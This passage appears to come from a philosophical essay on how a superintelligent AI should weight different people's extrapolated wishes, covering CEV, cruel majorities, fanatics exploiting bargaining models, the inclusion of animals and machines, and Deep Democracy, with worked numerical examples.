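The programmers have the best opportunity to favour themselves, but Yudkowsky holds that they deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He imagines an outsider advising them on what to do. She can't recommend herself, because the programmers will delete her name from her advice before reading it. She has to suggest a general policy, and she is unlikely to choose one that rewards people like Dennis, who thinks he should own the world.

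Yudkowsky applies the test to himself by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear they might be wrong. He would advise them to extrapolate everyone's wishes, and they would give him the same advice, since they couldn't persuade him to extrapolate only the wishes of Muslims.

Deleting names from a policy doesn't rule out unequal weighting. A billionaire who can't write "give it to me" can still write "weight people by wealth", and a professor can write "weight people by education". The test shows only that a policy must be general. Showing that it must also weight people equally takes a further premise, such as the presumption of equality that supported equal slices of the pie.

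A different argument, from Arbital, is that extrapolating everyone's wishes is a *Schelling point*, an option people can settle on without much discussion because it stands out. Suppose Alice asks Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to support an AI that follows her extrapolated wishes rather than Bob's. They have reason to agree only if they expect her wishes to be closer to their own than Bob's are, and then they might as well ask the programmers to include their own wishes directly.

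People can agree on a procedure more easily while nobody knows its outcome. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron would each refuse to have the other's figure built into an AI, and neither would want a figure halfway between. But they could agree that the AI should work out the mass from the evidence. People with opposed moral views may likewise accept a common procedure because each side expects it to prove them right. In Yudkowsky's hypothetical example, terrorists accept the procedure because they hope everyone will eventually embrace Islam.

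His remaining reason is to avoid conflict. If an AI will serve whoever builds it, every group has a motive to build it first or to sabotage the others. A group has less reason to fight if it expects its wishes to count equally no matter who builds the AI.

A commenter on Arbital doubted that equal weight for the living is the obvious point of agreement. Some people might want to count every creature whose wishes an AI can extrapolate, everyone who has ever lived, or future generations. A rich person might want wishes weighted by current influence. Equality among the living is probably easier to agree on than weighting by influence, since people would keep arguing about how to measure influence. But it isn't obvious enough to stop people who would lose by it from objecting.

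### A cruel majority

In 2004 Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might turn out to be kind once their wishes were extrapolated. The other 80% might then approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. Self-interest wouldn't stop them, because the rule harms nobody who votes on it. They might also vote to take away the kind minority's influence.

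Arbital describes a similar case with a cruel majority of 90%. Counting the strength of wishes gives the minority some protection. When 90 of 100 people want equally strongly to own artificial beings, the other ten can block the plan if each objects more than nine times as strongly, though Arbital assumes that they don't.

Suppose each owner creates one victim, who loses 100. The victims' total loss of 9,000 would decide the outcome if it counted, but they don't exist yet when the AI extrapolates the wishes of the living. The main problem here is therefore the victims' exclusion rather than the weights given to existing people, since equal weights would have protected the victims if they had been counted.

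A reader was uneasy that the proposal lacked a bill of rights. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn which rights are inalienable only from people, so programmers who wrote the list would be imposing their own view on everyone else. If he wrote down ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong. He would let programmers switch the AI off, or let one trusted person look at the result and answer yes or no, but he wouldn't let anyone adjust the result. He would also allow only about three attempts at defining the procedure, because programmers who kept trying until they liked the result would in effect be choosing it.

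Arbital develops this into a fallback procedure:

1. The AI works out what everyone alive would want, with equal weights. It disregards any worries they have about the check that follows.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. They can approve the result or reject it as too horrible to allow, but they can't amend it.
3. If they approve, the AI carries out the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out those parts of people's reasoning that would ignore the wishes and welfare of others if they had unchecked power.
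4. The contributors vote on this new result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

The defence of the exclusions in the third step is that people who would ignore everyone else if they could are in a poor position to complain when others ignore them. The contributors can also choose only between the two results and a shutdown, so they can't use the check to impose a future of their own design.

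But the procedure depends on the contributors being kinder than the majority. If they would also like to own artificial beings, they will approve the first result. The third step may also miss some people, since many could care sincerely about every living human and see nothing wrong with hurting a machine. The programmers would have to decide whether such people count as ignoring others, and if they decided so, they would be writing a right for machines into the procedure after all.

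### A lottery that rewards hatred

Arbital suggests settling the remaining disagreements with a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates bargain in an imaginary parliament. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery among the votes would decide the outcome, although it won't. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* calls this a "fake randomization step". The pretense gives small groups something to trade, because even 1% of the votes seems to carry a 1% chance of winning.

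Cederborg (2023) showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the pretence can be disastrous. He imagines a few fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and sincerely want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The heretics' delegates have to treat this as a real risk, so they will vote for a lesser punishment to remove it, and that punishment may still be horrific.

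In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and gave an example. Suppose 1% of people are fanatics. For everyone else, the best future is worth 1, an empty one is worth 0, and the fanatics' hell is worth −100. If a random person became dictator, each of the others would expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would therefore rather give the fanatics all the world's resources, and keep nothing, than leave the matter to the lottery.

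If a share p of the population are fanatics, the others' baseline falls below zero when hell is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as the best future is good. This threshold is four times if fanatics make up a fifth of the population, and about a million times if they are one in a million. A commenter on Cederborg's post thought true fanatics were too rare to matter, and that hardly anyone would still want eternal torture after proper reflection. Their rarity is reassuring only if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for a person. A very capable AI might be able to devise outcomes far worse than any we can imagine.

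The baseline tells us the worst deal the others would accept, which isn't necessarily the deal they would get. Suppose 100 people, one of them a fanatic, divide the world's resources by the Nash product, with the lottery as the disagreement point. If the fanatic gets a share t, it is worth t to her, and the rest is worth 1 − t to each of the others. Creating hell would be worth h to her, so her baseline is 0.01h. The rule picks the share that maximises

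(1.01 − t)⁹⁹ × (t − 0.01h)

which is t = 0.0101 + 0.0099h. The table compares this with her share if failing to agree would mean an empty future.

| Value of hell to the fanatic (owning everything = 1) | Her share, lottery baseline | Her share, empty baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 50 | 51% | 1% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |

The more the fanatic would enjoy hurting people, the more she gets for agreeing not to. She can end up with almost everything, even though each person has one delegate and an equal chance in the imaginary lottery. In the discussion below his post, Cederborg argues that removing religious fanatics wouldn't solve this, because the rule would then reward whoever was next most determined to do harm.

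Forbidding threats doesn't help either. The *Polymath* post proposes barring delegates from blackmail, without fully defining the term. But the fanatic isn't blackmailing anyone, because she would create hell even if she got nothing in return.

Measuring gains relative to an empty future solves the problem in the table but gives an advantage to anyone who wants that future. Such a person loses nothing if the talks fail, so the others have to offer her a lot. Cederborg points out that if the designers drop the imaginary lottery and count votes instead, any narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

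He proposes that the AI consider a wish about Steve only if the wish expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The same rule would protect everyone else in the group. This removes the fanatics' bargaining power, since heretics wouldn't approve of wishes to hurt them.

The rule leaves some hard cases. An inquisitor may believe that torturing Steve will save his soul, and so see the torture as concern for his well-being. Better knowledge might correct this belief, but the rule shouldn't have to rely on that. It is also unclear which wishes are about Steve. If his neighbour wants nobody to eat meat, her wish is about animals but would also limit what Steve can eat. And the rule doesn't protect beings outside the group, such as artificial beings that a cruel majority mistreats.

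### Who counts as everyone

The proposal includes all living humans and nobody else. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. People may be wrong to think that animals matter morally, and if they are right, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway. The extrapolated wishes of animals might also be very strange. Finally, people who care about animals can use their influence to protect them.

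Arbital points out that the first two reasons would equally justify leaving out most humans. The project's members could extrapolate only their own wishes, trusting that they would care about everyone else if that was right, and so avoid any horrors in other people's wishes. The case for including all humans but no other mammals therefore depends on the third reason and on coordination, since animals don't sponsor the project and won't oppose it if it ignores them.

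Arbital also says that the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can't oppose the project, and that the living can still decide to take their wishes into account. But small children and tribes who have never heard of AI can't influence the project either, and Arbital includes them. It argues that ignoring the dead is not as bad as ignoring powerless people who are alive, that these people will have to live in the resulting future, and that their relatives might object.

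The argument about living in the future is good, but it applies to a young elephant as much as to a child. A consistent strategic rule would exclude both, while a consistent moral rule would probably include both in some way.

People who want to give sentient animals and machines direct weight compare the proposal to one that extrapolates only men's wishes. Men might well care about women after enough reflection, but few women would want to depend on it. Depending on human reflection is even riskier for animals, given how people treat them on farms. An AI that expanded into space could create enormous numbers of conscious machines, and if humans turned out not to care about them, the suffering could be far greater than any on Earth so far.

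Arbital's answer is that a few people who care strongly can protect animals, because most people would gain little from harming them once technology has made everyone rich. If 1% of people object to cruelty with a strength of 101 each and the other 99% favour it with a strength of 1, the objectors win by 101 to 99. A few fanatics could exploit the same sensitivity to strong wishes. Under Yudkowsky's idea of listening more carefully for "no" than for "yes", the AI would treat the two groups differently, since the objectors want it to refrain from something and the fanatics want it to do something very specific.

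If animals were counted directly, with equal weight for each creature, chickens could outvote people because there are more of them. It is also hard to say what a chicken would want if it knew more and could follow moral arguments, or whether it would still be a chicken. Machine minds add another problem because they could be copied, and each copy would count. One suggestion is to count new beings only once they exist and to let those already counted decide whether to create them. This would stop the AI from making its task easier by filling the world with easily satisfied minds, though a majority might still create minds that shared its views.

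Yudkowsky fears that an AI that extrapolated a baby in isolation from other people might produce a super-intelligent infant instead of an adult, since babies have no plan to grow up. He uses this to argue against giving each person a separate AI from the start. If everyone decides together first, they can later choose to let individuals go their own way, but if the programmers start with separate individuals, there may be no way back to a joint decision.

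### Extrapolating a chosen few

Some people would rather extrapolate only a selected group. One reader who questioned Yudkowsky suggested that a few rare individuals might already have the vision that everyone else would reach with enough wisdom. Nobel laureates in the sciences are one possible group. The AI would then need to model only a few hundred minds, which might agree with each other more than humanity as a whole does. Losing a vote might seem minor if this made the future much better for everyone.

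Yudkowsky replies that the procedure is already based on what people would want if they were wiser. Programmers who chose the wise in advance would have to define wisdom themselves, which he calls taking over the world by proxy. Even the best people might not be good enough without extrapolation, and if the AI has to extrapolate their wishes, it could extrapolate everyone's.

This reply is a strong objection to choosing Nobel laureates, because committees select them for their discoveries, not their kindness, and extrapolation is supposed to supply the knowledge and intelligence anyway. The reply is less decisive if extrapolation works badly, because a group that started with better values would need less correction. But choosing that group would require certifying who is morally competent, which nobody can do.

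If the only difficulty is the number of people, a lottery that gives everyone the same chance of selection solves it without favouring anyone. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a wish shared by 20% of humanity would usually have the support of between 17.5% and 22.5%. The sample would almost certainly miss a group that makes up one in a million people, which could exclude fanatics but also people who know something important.

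### Deep Democracy

A more recent approach keeps equal weighting but relies less on agreement between people's extrapolated wishes. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, Tyler John (2025) proposes aligning very capable AI with a process that responds to everything each person values. He presents this as a next-best option for people who would otherwise align an AI with their own values. They may lack the power to do so, think it would be wrong, or fear that everyone else would try the same and start a destructive race.

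Under Deep Democracy, 51% of people couldn't simply overrule the rest. Results would depend on how many people care about something and how strongly they care, and John claims that everyone's values would have some place in the future. This would also hedge against moral error. If some things are vastly more valuable than others and we don't know which, a future with room for many views is likely to contain at least some of the most valuable things.

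John compares the ideal to what quadratic voting and bargaining theory are meant to capture. In a bargaining version, everyone could rate each possible future from 1 to 10, and the AI would choose the future whose ratings have the highest product. Suppose that of 100 people, one worries about wild animal suffering, 49 want to spread nature to other planets, and 50 don't mind either way.

| Future | The one objector | Each of the 49 | Each of the other 50 |
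|---|---|---|---|
| Spread plants and animals | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Spread plants only | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Leave the planets bare | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Spreading both plants and animals has a product of ratings about 19 times as high as spreading only plants, even though spreading only plants looks like an excellent compromise. The compromise multiplies the objector's rating by nine, but it lowers each of the other 49 ratings by a tenth, and those small losses compound. The compromise would win only if each of the 49 rated it above about 9.56. If the scale ran from 0 to 9 instead, with every rating one point lower, spreading animals would score zero and the compromise would win. Where the scale starts therefore determines whether the objector has almost no influence or can veto spreading animals.

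She would do better if people bargained over everything at once. If the 49 wanted her support on something she barely cared about, they could give way on the animals in return. But bargaining over the entire future would be extremely complicated, and it would still need a disagreement point.

The choice of baseline can favour some moral views over others. Suppose a woman cares about suffering everywhere and a man cares only about suffering in his own region. Compared with the present, plan A is worth 3 to her and 8 to him, and plan B is worth 5 to each. B wins by 25 to 24 when the gains are multiplied. Now suppose the baseline is the worst possible future, which is 1,000 worse than the present for her and 2 worse for him. A then wins by 10,030 to 7,035, because the extra 2 she gets from B is tiny relative to the more than 1,000 she gains under either plan. The person who most fears a terrible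 future loses influence when that future is the baseline.

One critic asked who would have a reason to adopt Deep Democracy. The critic argued that each individual would do better if her own AI served her, whatever other people's AIs did. A company sells AI for millions of separate tasks and may never need to choose one set of values for the world. Someone who controlled the world might achieve as much by acting on her own values if they were decent, and would be unlikely to choose Deep Democracy if they were bad. The critic also thought that trade already combines people's preferences in fine detail, and that redistributing wealth could give poor people more say.

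John argues that people would adopt a shared arrangement because most of them would get more from it than from a race or a dictator they dislike. This is plausible for people with little chance of winning the race, but it doesn't give the likely winners a reason to join, and their cooperation matters most. Trade has a similar limitation, because it weights people by what they own and leaves out anyone with nothing to offer.

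### If some people could win a fight

The moral argument for equality is that nobody's wishes matter more because of who she is. The strategic argument is that people can avoid a fight by agreeing to equal weights. The two arguments support the same weights only if people have roughly equal power. The Arbital commenter who questioned the Schelling point also noted that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. To prevent conflict, an agreement has to give each of them enough that fighting isn't worthwhile.

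Suppose three groups could fight for control of the first very capable AI. The fight would destroy a fifth of the future's value, and the winner would take the rest.

| Group | Share of population | Chance of winning | Expected share from fighting | Share with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 48% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| C | 60% | 10% | 8% | 60% |

Group A would rather fight than accept equal weights. To keep the peace, an agreement has to give A at least 48%, B at least 24% and C at least 8%. This leaves only the 20% that the fight would have destroyed to divide. If the groups split that equally per person, A ends up with 50%, B with 30% and C with 20%.

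A would accept equal weights only if a fight would destroy at least five sixths of the future's value. People are easier to satisfy if a small share already gives them most of what they want. If the benefit of a share grows with its square root, for example, the threshold for A falls to about 72%. With a vast increase in wealth, a small share might give people who mainly want long and happy lives most of what they want. More wealth does less for people who want the whole universe to follow their values, since every galaxy they concede is a loss to them.

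None of this shows that A's members morally deserve half of the future. The others might be right to give them the extra share to keep the peace, much as a city might be right to pay a ransom, but calling the result fair would confuse the strategic argument with the moral one. The strategic argument also provides no reason to give weight to people who can't fight, such as infants and uncontacted tribes, so the case for weighting them equally has to rest on the moral argument.

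Equal weights are easiest to agree on before anyone knows who is ahead. If each group's chance of winning matched its share of the population, A would expect 8% from fighting and 10% from equal weights, and B and C would gain too. Arbital recommends agreeing early and setting up checks to ensure that whoever later builds the AI keeps the agreement. The checks matter because, as a commenter on Cederborg's post pointed out, a party can sign a deal while it is weak and plan to break it once it is strong.
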